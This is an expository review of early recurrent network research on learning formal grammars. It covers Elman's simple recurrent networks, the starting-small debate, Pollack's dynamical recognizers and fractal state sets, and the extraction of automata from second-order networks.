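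If the inner probabilities depend on the first letter, retaining that letter also improves predictions within the inner string. Training then favors retaining it at each step where it helps prediction, so the information is still available at the end. The 1991 cluster analysis is consistent with this account. State vectors at the same point in the inner grammar were close together but slightly shifted according to the first letter. A DFA would need two complete copies of the inner states to keep track of that letter.

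More hidden units made it easier to retain the first letter, but only up to a point. In tests with 7 to 120 hidden units and 2 to 12 intervening letters, training time grew exponentially with the number of intervening letters at every network size.

Other training methods did better on the version with equal probabilities, so it was not difficult for all recurrent networks. Fahlman's network added hidden units one at a time, each with a recurrent connection only to itself, and its training took account of how a weight affected the unit's earlier activations. It learned the task perfectly in three of six runs, and in two others it made only one or two errors on 256 test strings. Fahlman also cites work by Smith and Zipser in which real-time recurrent learning succeeded in some runs, after 25,000 to 173,000 training strings.

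*Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) addressed the problem with a new architecture, usually called LSTM. Each memory cell feeds back into itself with a fixed weight, so it can hold a value over many steps and error signals can travel back through it without fading. Gates control when information enters and leaves the cells.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained LSTM networks on 256 strings from the embedded grammar, generated by choosing between branches with equal probability, and tested them on 256 others. A run counted as successful only if the legal next symbols were the most active outputs at every step of every string. Two of 150 runs failed. The fastest setting needed about 8,400 string presentations on average, compared with 182,000 for Fahlman's successful runs, though the two figures come from separate papers. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber found that output gates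 were essential for fast learning because the gates kept the stored first letter from disturbing the easier predictions within the inner string. They did not consider the task a serious test of long memory, since some strings require the network to retain the letter for only about nine steps.

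## Elman's networks trained on sentences with embedded clauses

Jeffrey Elman, at the University of California, San Diego, trained simple recurrent networks on English-like sentences with the kind of number agreement that the embedded Reber grammar imitated. The grammar of the main experiment allows clauses within clauses without limit, so no finite automaton recognises its language. Elman plotted the path of the state vector as the network read a sentence, rather than trying to extract an automaton.

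### Letters, words and word classes

In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman began with smaller prediction tasks. One used a random sequence of 1,000 consonants in which every b was followed by one a, every d by two i's and every g by three u's. After 200 passes, a network with 20 hidden units made small errors on the vowels and large ones on the consonants. It could predict when a consonant was due, but not which one. In another task, Elman joined 200 sentences into a string of 4,963 letters without spaces. The network's error was usually highest at the first letter of a word and fell as the word went on, so rises in the error roughly marked the word boundaries.

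The third task used whole words. Elman generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 nouns and verbs. Each word had its own input unit, so the input contained no information about the word's meaning or class. Elman trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict each next word, using six passes through the sentences.

Since several words could follow at most points in a sentence, Elman compared the network's outputs with the probability of each possible next word instead of with the word that actually came next. Elman estimated these probabilities by counting which words followed each sentence beginning in the corpus. The average cosine between the outputs and the probabilities was 0.916. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions and 0 when no position is nonzero in both.

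Elman then averaged the state vectors for each word over all its occurrences and clustered the 29 averages into a tree. The tree separated verbs from nouns. Among the nouns, it separated living from non-living things, then people from animals, and food from breakable objects. It grouped the verbs by whether they took a direct object.

Tony Plate warned Elman that averaging could produce such a tree without any learning. A state vector depends strongly on the preceding words, and nouns of the same kind tend to follow the same words, so their averages will be alike. Elman therefore clustered all 27,354 individual vectors and found the same tree, with every occurrence of a word on that word's own branch. This makes averaging a less likely explanation. But each word has its own input unit, which would tend to group the word's occurrences even in an untrained network, and Elman did not report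 clustering vectors from an untrained network as a control.

Elman also replaced "man" with an unknown word, "zog", and ran new sentences through the network without further training. In the new tree, "zog" took the place of "man". Training had never adjusted the weights from the input unit for "zog", so its position could only have come from the words before it.

### A grammar with relative clauses

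Short sentences with a fixed structure could not show whether a network can keep track of one clause while it reads another. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, used a grammar with these rules, where brackets mark an optional part:

- A sentence is a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop.
- A noun phrase is a name, a noun, or a noun with a relative clause.
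- A verb phrase is a verb (and a noun phrase).
- A relative clause is "who" followed by a noun phrase and a verb phrase, or "who" followed by a verb phrase.

The vocabulary consisted of John, Mary, "who", the full stop, and the singular and plural forms of four other nouns and six verbs. Each verb agreed in number with its subject. "Chase" and "feed" required an object, "see" and "hear" could take one, and "walk" and "live" could not. In "dog who boys feed sees girl", the dog is already the object of "feed", so no noun may follow that verb.

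A relative clause can contain another, as in "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear". After "boys who girls who dog", the next three verbs must be singular, plural and plural, because the innermost clause ends first. An automaton needs a different state for each pattern of singular and plural subjects still waiting for their verbs. There are 2^k patterns for k subjects, so no finite number of states is enough for every depth. However, Elman's training sentences had at most 16 words, so a large finite automaton could have handled all of them.

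The network had 70 hidden units. Elman trained it in four phases, each with five passes through a new set of 10,000 sentences. The lengths below include the full stop.

| Phase | Sentences with relative clauses | Average length | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3.46 | 4 |
| 2 | 25% | 3.92 | 13 |
| 3 | 50% | 4.38 | 13 |
| 4 | 75% | 6.02 | 16 |

On new sentences like those of phase 4, the average error against the estimated probabilities was 0.177, compared with 12.45 before training, and the average cosine was 0.852. Elman does not define the error measure, but Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, believe it was the city-block distance, the sum of the absolute differences between output and probability over all output units. The error before training supports this, because an untrained network gives all 26 outputs values near 0.5, which is a distance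 of 12 to 13 from any set of probabilities.

The estimated probabilities were a poor standard for long sentences. Few sentences in a corpus share their first ten words, so the counts often give a probability of 1 to whatever word came next. Rohde and Plaut estimated probabilities the same way from 250,000 sentences of a similar grammar and compared them with the exact values calculated from the grammar. The estimates had an average cosine of 0.934 with the exact values, whereas their networks, trained on only 10,000 sentences, reached 0.992. Elman's 0.852 may therefore understate how well his network had learned.

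The network's predictions for single sentences show more clearly what it had learned. In "boys who Mary chases feed cats", it predicted a plural verb after "chases", to agree with "boys", although the nearest noun, "Mary", is singular. In a simple sentence, it would have predicted an object after "chases". Elman describes such examples as representative but gives no error rates for different depths or types of clause.

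### Paths through the state space

Cluster trees show which state vectors are alike but not how the network moves from one to the next. To follow this movement in 70 dimensions, Elman used principal-component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The analysis ran the training sentences through the finished network and recorded every state vector h. From these vectors it computed their mean m and their covariance matrix C, which records how each pair of units varies together. The components are the vectors v_k that satisfy

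C v_k = λ_k v_k

where λ_k is the variance along component k. The position of a state on that component is z_k = v_k · (h − m). A plot of z_k after each word gives the state's trajectory in one dimension.

Elman compared two sentences that had not been in the training data, "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy". The relative clause is the same in both, so only the first noun determines the form of the main verb. On the second component, the two trajectories stayed apart throughout the clause and converged once the network had read the main verb, when the subject's number no longer mattered.

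Verbs had different positions on the first and third components depending on whether they took an object. On the first and eleventh, the network's state followed roughly the same path through a relative clause as through a main clause, but shifted to one side, and it shifted again for a clause inside the relative clause. These shifts became unreliable after about three levels of embedding. This did more harm when a relative clause interrupted the main clause than when it came at the end, because the network still had to predict the main verb after the interruption.

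Such a plot shows that the state vectors differed according to whether the subject was singular or plural, and when that difference appeared and disappeared. It also shows similarities between states that an automaton's transition table leaves out. An automaton needs separate states for a main clause and for the same words in a relative clause, but in Elman's plots the state vectors for one are approximately a shifted copy of those for the other.

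Unlike an extracted automaton, a trajectory plot gives no transition rule that a researcher could run on new strings. It also leaves out most of the state, since points that coincide on two components may be far apart on the other 68. Elman chose the components after inspecting the trajectories, and with 70 to choose from, some are likely to separate any two sentences. He also used the eleventh component, which shows that a component's variance is a poor guide to how much it matters for the task. Elman notes that the method is linear and so may give an incomplete picture of the computation.

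Like the Reber clusters, the plots do not show whether the network used the differences they reveal. Elman did not report shifting the state along the second component just before the main verb to see whether the prediction changed from "chases" to "chase". But the 2018 survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* describes techniques introduced in *Finding Structure in Time* and its successors as still relevant.

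Elman compared the words of a sentence to the numbers of a combination lock, each of which moves the lock into a new state. A combination lock is a finite automaton, whereas Elman's network had a continuum of states. In *Connectionist Sentence Processing in Perspective*, Steedman (1999) considers such networks closer to statistical part-of-speech taggers, programs that assign each word its grammatical class, than to parsers or grammars. Steedman's comparison fits the prediction task, which never requires the network to identify which noun belongs to which verb.

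### Starting small

Elman introduced the four phases of training because networks given the full mixture of sentences from the beginning did not master even the training data, as he reports in *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993). A network might match "boys" with a distant main verb but wrongly predict the plural "chase" after "girl" in the clause between them. Elman got the same result with several architectures, starting weights and learning settings.

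Training succeeded when Elman added complex sentences gradually. The 1993 article describes five phases, the last with only complex sentences, while the 1991 article describes four, the last with 75% complex sentences. Both give the same final scores, 0.177 and 0.852, so they probably describe the same result, and one of the schedules is likely to be wrong.

Children hear complex sentences from the start, so Elman also tried using the same sentences throughout training and gradually increasing the network's memory. In the first phase, the program reset the context units to 0.5 after every third or fourth word, which erased the network's record of the earlier words. The interval grew to four or five words, then five or six, then six or seven, and the last phase had no resets. The first phase took 12 passes instead of five, but the final performance was as good as with staged sentences.

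Elman argued that both methods work because they initially limit the network to short, simple patterns. From these it learns word classes, grammatical number and what each verb requires, all of which it needs before it can make sense of relative clauses. A network trained on the full mixture from the start is more likely to settle on a solution that works only part of the time. Gradient descent makes small changes, so the network may never leave such a solution. Learning also slows as the weights grow, because each weight change is proportional to the slope of the logistic function, which is 0.25 when a unit's activation is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when it is 0.99.

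The same properties can make a simple start harmful. A network trained on exclusive-or (output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1) without the case of two 1s typically learns ordinary "or" and fails to correct itself later. Elman acknowledged this and suggested that noisier data at the start could help by delaying the network's commitment to a solution. The explanation therefore does not predict whether starting small will help or hurt on a new task.

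### Rohde and Plaut's replication

Rohde and Plaut used the same architecture, with 6,936 adjustable weights, and found no need to start small. One of their grammars was much like Elman's. The others added restrictions on meaning; for example, only people could walk something, and what they walked had to be a dog. In some, these restrictions also linked a noun to the contents of its relative clause.

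They compared two schedules of 26 passes each. One used a corpus with 75% complex sentences throughout, and the other began with simple sentences and reached that corpus after 15 passes. They trained 20 networks for each schedule and grammar, 240 in all, and averaged the results of the best 16 of every 20. The staged schedule was no better for any of the six grammars and was significantly worse overall. The advantage of using the complex corpus from the start was greater when relative clauses always respected the restrictions than when they never did. Leaving out the worst four runs may hide occasional failures, but it cannot explain how most networks learned a task that Elman's could not.

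Their training settings differed in several ways:

| Setting | Elman | Rohde and Plaut |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | within ±0.001 | within ±1.0 |
| Learning rate | 0.1, later 0.06 | 0.004, later 0.0003 |
| Momentum | none | 0.9 |
| Outputs | independent | forced to sum to 1 |
| Error measure in training | squared error | divergence, based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual next word |

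Rohde and Plaut then removed the known differences between their simplest grammar and Elman's, and trained networks with settings similar to his. The squared error was 0.088 with the full mixture and 0.107 with staging, compared with 0.0042 under their own settings. These settings made learning much worse on either schedule, which is the best available explanation of the original failure, but it is incomplete because the new runs did not reproduce the success of staging. Elman also did not report how many passes the failed networks received.

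Rohde and Plaut changed all the settings together, so we can't tell from their results which one was responsible. The tiny starting weights are a plausible cause. With 70 hidden units and weights within ±0.001, a small difference between two state vectors initially shrinks by a factor of roughly 800 at each word. Such a network can hardly carry a subject's number across even one word until training has enlarged its weights. With weights within ±1.0, much of the difference carries over to the next word even before training.

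Rohde and Plaut did find that staging helped in one case, where every sentence in the final corpus was complex and the relative clauses gave no information about the nouns they modified, not even their number. Staging reduced the divergence from 0.105 to 0.064. This case resembles the embedded Reber grammar with equal probabilities, where nothing in the inner string helped the network to retain the first letter. Rohde and Plaut argue that natural language is different because the words between a subject and its verb are usually related to the subject. They add that simple recurrent networks learn short patterns before long ones anyway, as Servan-Schreiber and colleagues observed, so nobody needs to impose that order.

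The dispute mattered beyond network training because Mark Gold had proved in 1967 that there are limits to what can be learned from grammatical examples alone. Rohde and Plaut correctly point out that his proof rules out learning even the full class of regular languages this way, although Elman wrote that it allows regular languages to be learned. Rohde and Plaut reply in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999), the longer journal account of their work, that the proof assumes examples may arrive in virtually any order. If sentences occur with stable probabilities, the absence of an expected word is evidence, and a network trained on prediction can use it.

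Rohde and Plaut did not directly test a growing memory in their 1997 experiments, but they mentioned preliminary results that suggested no benefit. They also wrote that Elman's networks had learned less well with limited memory than with staged sentences, whereas Elman had reported equally good final performance with both.

Recent work has mostly tested whether limited memory helps learning, which is a weaker claim than that learning fails without it. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports a benefit from fading memory in transformers, networks that normally have direct access to all the earlier words in their input. The memory limit did not loosen during training, so the study did not retest Elman's schedule. According to the same paper, earlier studies of staged training data found no consistent benefit. *Beyond Static and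 Linear* (2026) comes closer to Elman's schedule by comparing a memory limit that loosens during training with one that tightens, but it evaluates how well the models match human language processing. For human learners, the review *More is more in language learning* finds little or no evidence that limited cognitive capacity is an advantage.

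## Pollack's dynamical recognizers and learning by sudden transition

Elman's networks tracked nested clauses through small shifts of the state vector, which have no counterpart in a finite automaton. Jordan Pollack, then at Ohio State University, defined dynamical recognizers, a general class of machines that hold their state in real numbers, and asked which languages they could recognise. He trained second-order networks on parity and Tomita's strings, and studied how they learned and which states they used.

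### A state made of real numbers

A dynamical recognizer has four parts:

- a state space Z, which is a region of k-dimensional space, with a start point z(0);
- a finite alphabet;
- one transformation of Z for each symbol;
- a decision function G, which assigns 1 (accept) or 0 (reject) to every point of Z.

The machine reads a string by applying the transformation for each symbol in turn, then applies G to the final point. A second-order network fits this definition because each symbol has its own array of weights. A finite automaton also fits it. Each state becomes a point with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0, and each symbol becomes a matrix that moves these points according to the transition table.

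The definition is meaningful only if the transformations and the decision function are simple. Moore (1998), in *Dynamical recognizers*, points out that if any encoding of strings as numbers is allowed, every valid string can be encoded as 1 and every other string as 0, which leaves the machine nothing to compute. Pollack therefore assumed linear or nearly linear transformations and a decision function no more complicated than a flat cut through the state space or a convex region.

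Even under these limits, a machine that stores a single number, z, can recognise balanced parentheses, which no finite automaton can do. z starts at 1. An opening parenthesis halves it, a closing parenthesis doubles it modulo 2, and the machine accepts if z ends above 0.75.

| String | Successive values of z | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 1 | accept |
| (() | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 | reject |
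| )( | 1, 0, 0 | reject |

After k unmatched opening brackets, z is 2^(−k), so it works as a counter. An unmatched closing bracket doubles z from 1 to 2, which is 0 modulo 2. Neither halving nor doubling changes 0, so 0 is a trap state.

The machine has infinitely many states but a very short description. It needs precise arithmetic because, at a depth of 50 brackets, z is about 9 × 10^(−16), and an error of that size could change the count or make z equal to the trap value. Casey later proved that noise limits such machines to regular languages if they must handle strings of any length.

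### The parity transition

Pollack's parity network had two state units, a separate output unit and 18 weights. He trained it on 13 labelled strings of at most five symbols, truncating the gradient after one step back. After about 200 epochs it also classified much longer strings correctly.

Pollack looked at the network's behaviour in the limit because tests on longer strings cannot show that it will work at every length. He used strings of only 1s because they change the parity at every symbol and are the most likely to expose a failure. He saved the weights after each epoch and plotted the output for the first 25 of these strings.

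At first the network gave the same output for all strings except the shortest. From epoch 60 to epoch 80 it became better at separating short strings. At epoch 84 the output still converged to a single value as the string grew longer, so long odd and long even strings produced nearly the same output. At epoch 85 the output settled into alternating between two values. The gap between them soon became wide enough for a threshold to separate odd strings from even ones at any length.

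Such a change, in which a small adjustment of the parameters alters a system's long-run behaviour, is called a bifurcation. The hand-built parity network from the first section is an example, since it keeps its two states apart only if its weights H are larger than 2. When the difference D between its two state units is small, reading a 1 multiplies D by approximately −H/2, so each 1 shrinks the difference if H is below 2. If H is above 2, a small difference grows until the logistic function flattens and stops the growth.

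With H = 1.99, D therefore shrinks to 0. With H = 2.01 it ends up alternating between 0.12 and −0.12, and with H = 2.2 between 0.50 and −0.50. Just above the critical value, the gap grows in proportion to the square root of H − 2, so it opens steeply. Gradient descent can then widen it with small changes to the weights.

In *Language Induction by Phase Transition in Dynamical Recognizers*, the conference version of the work, Pollack (1990) presented this as a new form of machine inference. The network's performance on short strings had improved over many epochs, and only its behaviour in the limit changed abruptly. He compared the change to sudden insight in human problem solving, but the experiment gives no evidence that the two share a mechanism.

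The bifurcation diagram covers one network reading strings of 1s. Parity also requires the network to keep its two states apart while it reads 0s, and in a trained network the weights for 0 can differ from those for 1. Alternating on strings of 1s is therefore necessary but not sufficient for recognising parity at every length.

Bifurcations can also disrupt training. In *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023) studied networks of rectified linear units (ReLU), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. They proved that in one class of these networks the error gradient tends to infinity or zero at certain bifurcations, which may explain sudden jumps in the error during training.

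### Tomita's strings and fractal state sets

Pollack used a network with three state units, an output unit and 32 weights for the Tomita languages. He ran each training set ten times from random starting weights, for up to 1,000 epochs. A run converged if the output was above 0.6 for every accepted string and below 0.4 for every rejected one.

| Language | Runs that converged, of 10 | Average epochs |
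|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 54 |
| 2 | 2 | 787 |
| 3 | 7 | 213 |
| 4 | 10 | 251 |
| 5 | 8 | 637 |
| 6 | 0 | – |
| 7 | 5 | 595 |

The averages cover only the runs that converged, so the figure for language 2 comes from two runs. According to the article, the percentages refer to convergence within 100 cycles, but most of the averages are far above 100, so the 100 is probably a misprint for 1,000.

Pollack had earlier trained one network per language to a stricter standard, restarting the network for language 6 several times. He examined how these seven networks classified all strings of up to nine symbols. None had learned the minimal automaton for its language. The network for language 1, which should accept only strings of 1s, also accepted a 0 followed by a long run of 1s. Its training set included the rejected string 10111111, so the network could retain the effect of a 0 for six symbols,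 but not indefinitely. Pollack found that his networks generally failed to learn trap states.

He then counted the states with a program that started from the initial state vector, applied both symbols to every new vector it found, and treated all vectors in the same small cube as one state. If a network behaves like a finite automaton with tight clusters, the count should stop growing once the cubes are small enough. For some networks, the count kept growing as the cubes shrank.

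For language 7, Pollack estimated the correlation dimension of the set of states. This dimension is d if the share of pairs of points closer than a distance ε falls in proportion to ε^d as ε shrinks. It is 0 for a finite set of points, 1 for a smooth curve and 2 for a surface. The estimate was 1.4, which suggests that the set is a fractal, with further detail at every scale.

Fractals arise naturally in such networks. If each symbol squeezes the whole state space into a smaller region, the reachable states form two shrunken copies of the whole set, one for 0 and one for 1. Each copy contains two smaller copies, and so on. Pollack recognised the same process in iterated function systems, which draw fractals by repeatedly applying randomly chosen transformations to a point.

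Pollack concluded that the networks for languages 3, 6 and 7 were in theory infinite-state machines. But a fractal set of states does not by itself make the language non-regular. Two state vectors can differ and still lead to the same answer after every continuation, as those within a cluster did in the networks trained on the Reber grammar. Only differences that affect some later answer determine whether the language is regular.

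### Testing whether a network's language is regular

Blair and Pollack devised a test that counts only those differences. Their networks had two state units, so every state was a point in a square. Each network had 17 adjustable parameters: six weights for each of the two symbols, three for the line that separates accepted from rejected states, and two for the start point. Unlike the 1991 networks, these learned from the full gradient.

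The test has four steps:

1. Find all the points that the network can reach from its start point.
2. Divide them into accepted and rejected points.
3. Split any piece in which the same symbol sends some points to one piece and others to another.
4. Repeat the third step until no piece needs splitting.

This is the minimisation procedure for automata, applied to points of the state space. If S_i is the division after i rounds, and w₀ and w₁ are the transformations for the two symbols, then

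S_(i+1) = S_i ∨ w₀⁻¹(S_i) ∨ w₁⁻¹(S_i)

Here w₀⁻¹(S_i) groups points by which piece of S_i a 0 sends them to, so each group is the pre-image of a piece. The operation ∨ combines the divisions by taking all overlaps between their pieces.

Each round yields an automaton whose states are the pieces. An arrow labeled with a symbol runs from one piece to another if the symbol moves at least one point from the first to the second. Blair and Pollack proved that if each piece has only one outgoing arrow per symbol, the automaton matches the network exactly.

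The proof follows a string symbol by symbol. The automaton starts in the piece that contains the network's start point. When the network reads a symbol, its state vector moves to a point in some piece, and an arrow for that symbol must lead there. There is only one such arrow, so the automaton moves to the same piece. After the last symbol, the piece lies entirely on the accepting or the rejecting side, so the automaton and the network give the same answer. Further rounds change nothing, because a split would require two points in one piece that the same symbol sends to different pieces.

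For a non-regular language, the splitting never ends. In the parenthesis machine, each round separates one more depth of nesting. The first separates z = 1 from all other values, the second splits off 0.5, because a closing bracket takes it to 1, and the third splits off 0.25.

A computer cannot track infinitely many points, so Blair and Pollack rounded every state to the nearest point of a grid, which guarantees that the splitting ends. They then compared the automata from a 200 × 200 grid and a 500 × 500 grid. The language is probably regular if both automata are the same size, and probably not regular if the finer grid gives a much larger one.

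They trained one network for each language. The table gives the automaton sizes at the point when the network had learned its training strings.

| Language | Epochs to learn the strings | States, 200 × 200 | States, 500 × 500 | First found regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 2 | epoch 200 |
| 2 | 600 | 341 | 881 | not by epoch 10,000 |
| 3 | 400 | 272 | 808 | not by epoch 10,000 |
| 4 | 200 | 2,052 | 7,248 | epoch 400 |
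| 5 | 800 | 21 | 7 | epoch 800 |
| 6 | 200 | 7,123 | 39,200 | epoch 600 |
| 7 | 600 | 264 | 806 | not by epoch 10,000 |

Once the networks for languages 4 and 6 had become regular, the automata extracted from them at both resolutions had four and three states respectively, the same sizes as Tomita's minimal automata. Blair and Pollack normally ran the test every 200 epochs, but for language 4 they found the exact epoch of the change. At epoch 371 the network classified all its training strings correctly, and the finer grid gave an automaton with up to 2,564 states. At epoch 372 the splitting stopped after three steps and produced Tomita's four-state automaton. The weights moved a total distance of only 0.004 between the two epochs.

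The network for language 1 learned a trap state, so second-order networks can learn one. A 0 sent every state to the rejecting side, and any 1s that followed kept it there. Blair and Pollack had changed the gradient, the start point and the output layer since the 1991 experiments, so it is unclear which change made the difference.

The result for language 5 shows that a network can recognize a regular language without its states forming visible clusters. The network's reachable states looked like scattered points, yet the finer grid gave an automaton with only seven states. The evidence is weaker here because the coarser grid gave 21 states, and a third resolution would have shown whether seven was the final number. If it was, the network had learned a different regular language from Tomita's, because the procedure merges all equivalent states and Tomita's language needs only four.

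The early rounds of splitting can reveal rules that hold for strings of any length, even when the language a network accepts is not regular. For example, they showed that the network trained on language 2 rejected every string ending in 1 or in 110 and accepted every repetition of 10. No finite automaton describes all of that network's behavior.

Blair and Pollack stress that their comparison of grid sizes is empirical evidence, not a proof. This limitation is hard to avoid, because Moore proved that no algorithm can decide, for every dynamical recognizer with linear transformations and integer coefficients, whether its language is regular. An exact calculation can confirm that a network's language is regular if the splitting ends, but while the splitting continues, there is no general way to know that it will never end.

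The networks that learned non-regular languages still classified all of Tomita's training strings correctly. Blair and Pollack argue that a language can be simple for a small network but complicated for a finite automaton. The network has only 17 parameters, so its description of a non-regular language is about as compact as a small automaton. They suggest that more comprehensive training sets might steer networks towards regular languages.

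### Pollack's conjecture about attractors and grammars

Pollack ended his 1991 article with a conjecture. As strings grow longer, a recognizer's states approach an attractor, and the decision function cuts through it. He proposed that the language depends on where the cut falls:

- between separate fixed points or cycles, the language is regular;
- through a self-similar region, it is context-free;
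- through a chaotic region, it is context-sensitive.

The context-sensitive languages are a larger class that includes the context-free ones, and a machine can recognise them with memory proportional to the length of the string. The conjecture mattered to Pollack because regular languages describe the nested clauses of human language poorly. If training could shape the right kind of attractor, a network might acquire this nested structure without explicit recursive rules. He counted six theorems that needed proof or disproof.

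Later work supported the link between self-similar sets and context-free languages. Recognising such a language generally requires a stack, and Moore stored the whole stack in one number. Adding a symbol to the top of the stack moves the number into a smaller interval reserved for that symbol, and removing the symbol reverses the move. The possible values form a Cantor set, a fractal with gaps at every scale. If the gaps are wide enough, trying to remove the wrong symbol moves the number far outside the normal range, so the machine can detect the error. Piecewise-linear transformations can therefore recognise every deterministic context-free language, meaning one that a stack machine can recognise without ever having more than one possible move.

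Tabor's *Fractal Encoding of Context Free Grammars in Connectionist Networks* (2000) extended the idea to several dimensions. He defined machines whose moves on a fractal correspond to adding and removing stack symbols, and proved that they recognise exactly the context-free languages. Unlike an ordinary trained network, these machines may choose nondeterministically which transformation to apply. The work concerns what networks can represent, not whether training can produce those representations.

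The same results count against a strict version of the conjecture. Some context-free languages are beyond any deterministic recognizer that uses polynomial or piecewise-linear transformations. Moore's example is a language whose strings list some words and then repeat one of them backwards. After reading the list, the recognizer must be in a state from which it will accept the reversal of any listed word and nothing else. With m possible words, there are 2^m sets that could have been listed, and each needs its own region of the state space. For large m, these transformations cannot divide a space of fixed dimension into enough regions. Pollack's networks use the logistic function, which is neither polynomial nor piecewise linear, so the limit does not apply directly to them.

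Some linear recognizers also accept languages that are not context-free. One such language consists of strings in which the same word appears on both sides of a marker. The recognizer stores the first copy in the digits of a number, much as Moore's stack does, and removes its symbols in the order they arrived. The class of language therefore depends on how the machine uses its stored digits as well as on the shape of the set.

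Tabor found a further difficulty in a variant of the parenthesis machine. This variant multiplies its state by a number a for each opening bracket and by b for each closing bracket, and accepts as soon as the state is back to at least 1. With a = 1/2 and b = 2, it accepts after n opening brackets followed by n closing ones. In general, the number of closing brackets required is the smallest whole number that is at least qn, where q = −log(a)/log(b). The language is context-free if q is rational, but not if q is irrational.

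Almost every small change to a or b makes q irrational, so even a tiny training error would make the network's language no longer context-free. But if q is 0.99, the machine still requires the correct number of closing brackets for every run shorter than 100. Networks with nearly the same weights can therefore behave almost identically on ordinary strings even though their languages belong to different classes.

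### Merging states and sudden generalisation

Gradient descent reduces errors only on short strings, yet it can produce a network that works on strings of any length. Neither the parity experiment nor the regularity test explains why. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, studied this question with a version of parity. They trained a first-order network with 100 rectified linear units on all strings of up to ten symbols. In successful runs, the network also classified longer strings correctly, in tests up to length 10,000.

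At every epoch, they built an automaton from the network's state vectors for the training strings, treating nearly identical vectors as one state. The automaton had few states at first because the small starting weights kept the vectors close together. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each string, which amounts to memorising the training set. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once enough had merged for every transition to lead to an existing state, the automaton was finite, and the error on long strings fell at all lengths at once.

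The proposed cause of the merging is continuity. Suppose two strings require the same output after every continuation, and the network already gives the right answers for one of them. Nearby state vectors produce similar outputs, so moving the other string's vector closer also improves its answers. van Rossem and Saxe modelled two nearby state vectors that gradient descent can move freely, and derived the squared distance between them at the end of training:

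d² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²)

B measures how much the correct outputs for the two strings differ over all the continuations in the training set. A is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with the number of these continuations. If the correct outputs ever differ, B is positive and the vectors stay apart. If the outputs always agree, B is 0, and the distance falls to zero when A is negative.

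The model predicts that merging requires enough data and small starting weights, and that it begins with longer strings. The experiments matched these predictions. As van Rossem and Saxe varied the size of the training set and the scale of the starting weights, accuracy on strings of length 100 jumped from 50% to 100% across a sharp boundary. In the main experiment, all 103,460 pairs of strings that merged required the same outputs after every continuation.

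Many pairs of equivalent vectors never merged, so the final automaton had far more than two states, but minimisation reduced it to the two-state parity automaton. The model offers a reason why trained networks keep redundant states, as the larger networks did on the Reber grammar. Merging is unnecessary once the automaton is finite, and some equivalent vectors never come close enough to attract each other.

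The initial memorising phase has a separate explanation. A longer string passes through the same weights more often, so each training step moves its state vector further. Van Rossem and Saxe showed that two equivalent vectors moving at different speeds can first drift apart and merge only later. They found the same overall pattern with tanh units and on randomly generated automata with up to seven states. In a small transformer trained on modular subtraction, the attention patterns merged but the hidden states did not.

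Merging can still go wrong if the training strings are too short. A string of the maximum length has no continuations in the training set, so only its own label can prevent a false merger. In parity the label identifies the state, but in most languages several states share a label. Van Rossem and Saxe state that training on all strings up to a length equal to the number of states in the correct automaton guarantees an equivalent automaton. Without further assumptions, this claim is too strong, because a larger learned automaton can agree with the correct one on all those strings and differ on longer ones.

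The model also assumes a network flexible enough to move each state vector almost independently, which is unrealistic for Pollack's parity network, with its two state units and 13 training strings. The bifurcation is a more direct explanation for that network. The merging account may be more useful for the Tomita results. Those training sets contain few pairs of strings with matching continuations, so little in the data would push equivalent states together, and a network could fit every string without forming a finite automaton.

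## Second-order networks and extraction by dividing the state space

Pollack trained his second-order networks on Tomita's small set of strings with a truncated gradient, and none of them learned the minimal automaton for its language. A group at the University of Maryland and the NEC Research Institute trained similar networks with the full gradient and more strings, and these networks came much closer to the intended languages. The group also developed a procedure for extracting an automaton from a network without knowing the grammar.

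In 1990, Giles, Sun and colleagues reported the first of these experiments in *Higher Order Recurrent Networks & Grammatical Inference*. They trained networks with three, four or five state units to recognize Tomita's language 5, the strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. Training began with 30 strings of up to four symbols, which is how many non-empty strings of those lengths exist. The researchers then added about 30 misclassified strings of up to ten symbols. Usually within 500 epochs, the network correctly classified all of the roughly two million strings of up to 20 symbols.

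More information went into the result than the 60 training strings. To find all the misclassified strings, the researchers had to compare the network's answers with the correct labels for all 2,046 non-empty strings of up to ten symbols. The test on longer strings is still good evidence, because language 5 has no trap state.

During training, the state vectors gathered around three points besides the initial vector. Giles and colleagues treated these three clusters and the initial vector as four states, recorded how each symbol moved the network between them, and obtained the correct four-state automaton. Other starting weights led to diagrams with extra states, and they warned that extraction might be difficult for more complicated grammars.

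They also connected a second-order network to an external stack so it could learn context-free languages. A network with three state units learned balanced parentheses in 20 epochs from fifty strings of up to eight symbols, and it made no errors on strings of up to 20 symbols. The stack did most of the computation in this case, and the network had to learn only a very simple part of the machine.

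### Why the group preferred second-order weights

Second-order weights have the same form as a transition table. The group expected this to make learning easier. It also makes it easy to write a known automaton into the weights, as a later section describes. Giles and colleagues reported in 1990, without giving figures, that a first-order network could also learn language 5 but that a second-order network learned it much faster.

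Goudreau, Giles and colleagues (1994), in *First-Order Versus Second-Order Single-Layer Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared what the two designs can represent, regardless of how they are trained. They proved that, among networks with threshold units (which output only 0 or 1) and no separate output layer, second-order networks can represent everything first-order networks can and more.

A second-order network can copy a first-order one by using the same state weights for every symbol, W_ijk = W_ij, and adding a unit c that always stays at 1. The weight W_ick from this unit then supplies the amount V_ik + b_i that the first-order network adds when it reads symbol k. The reverse does not hold, because a first-order network cannot track odd parity if one of its state units is also the output.

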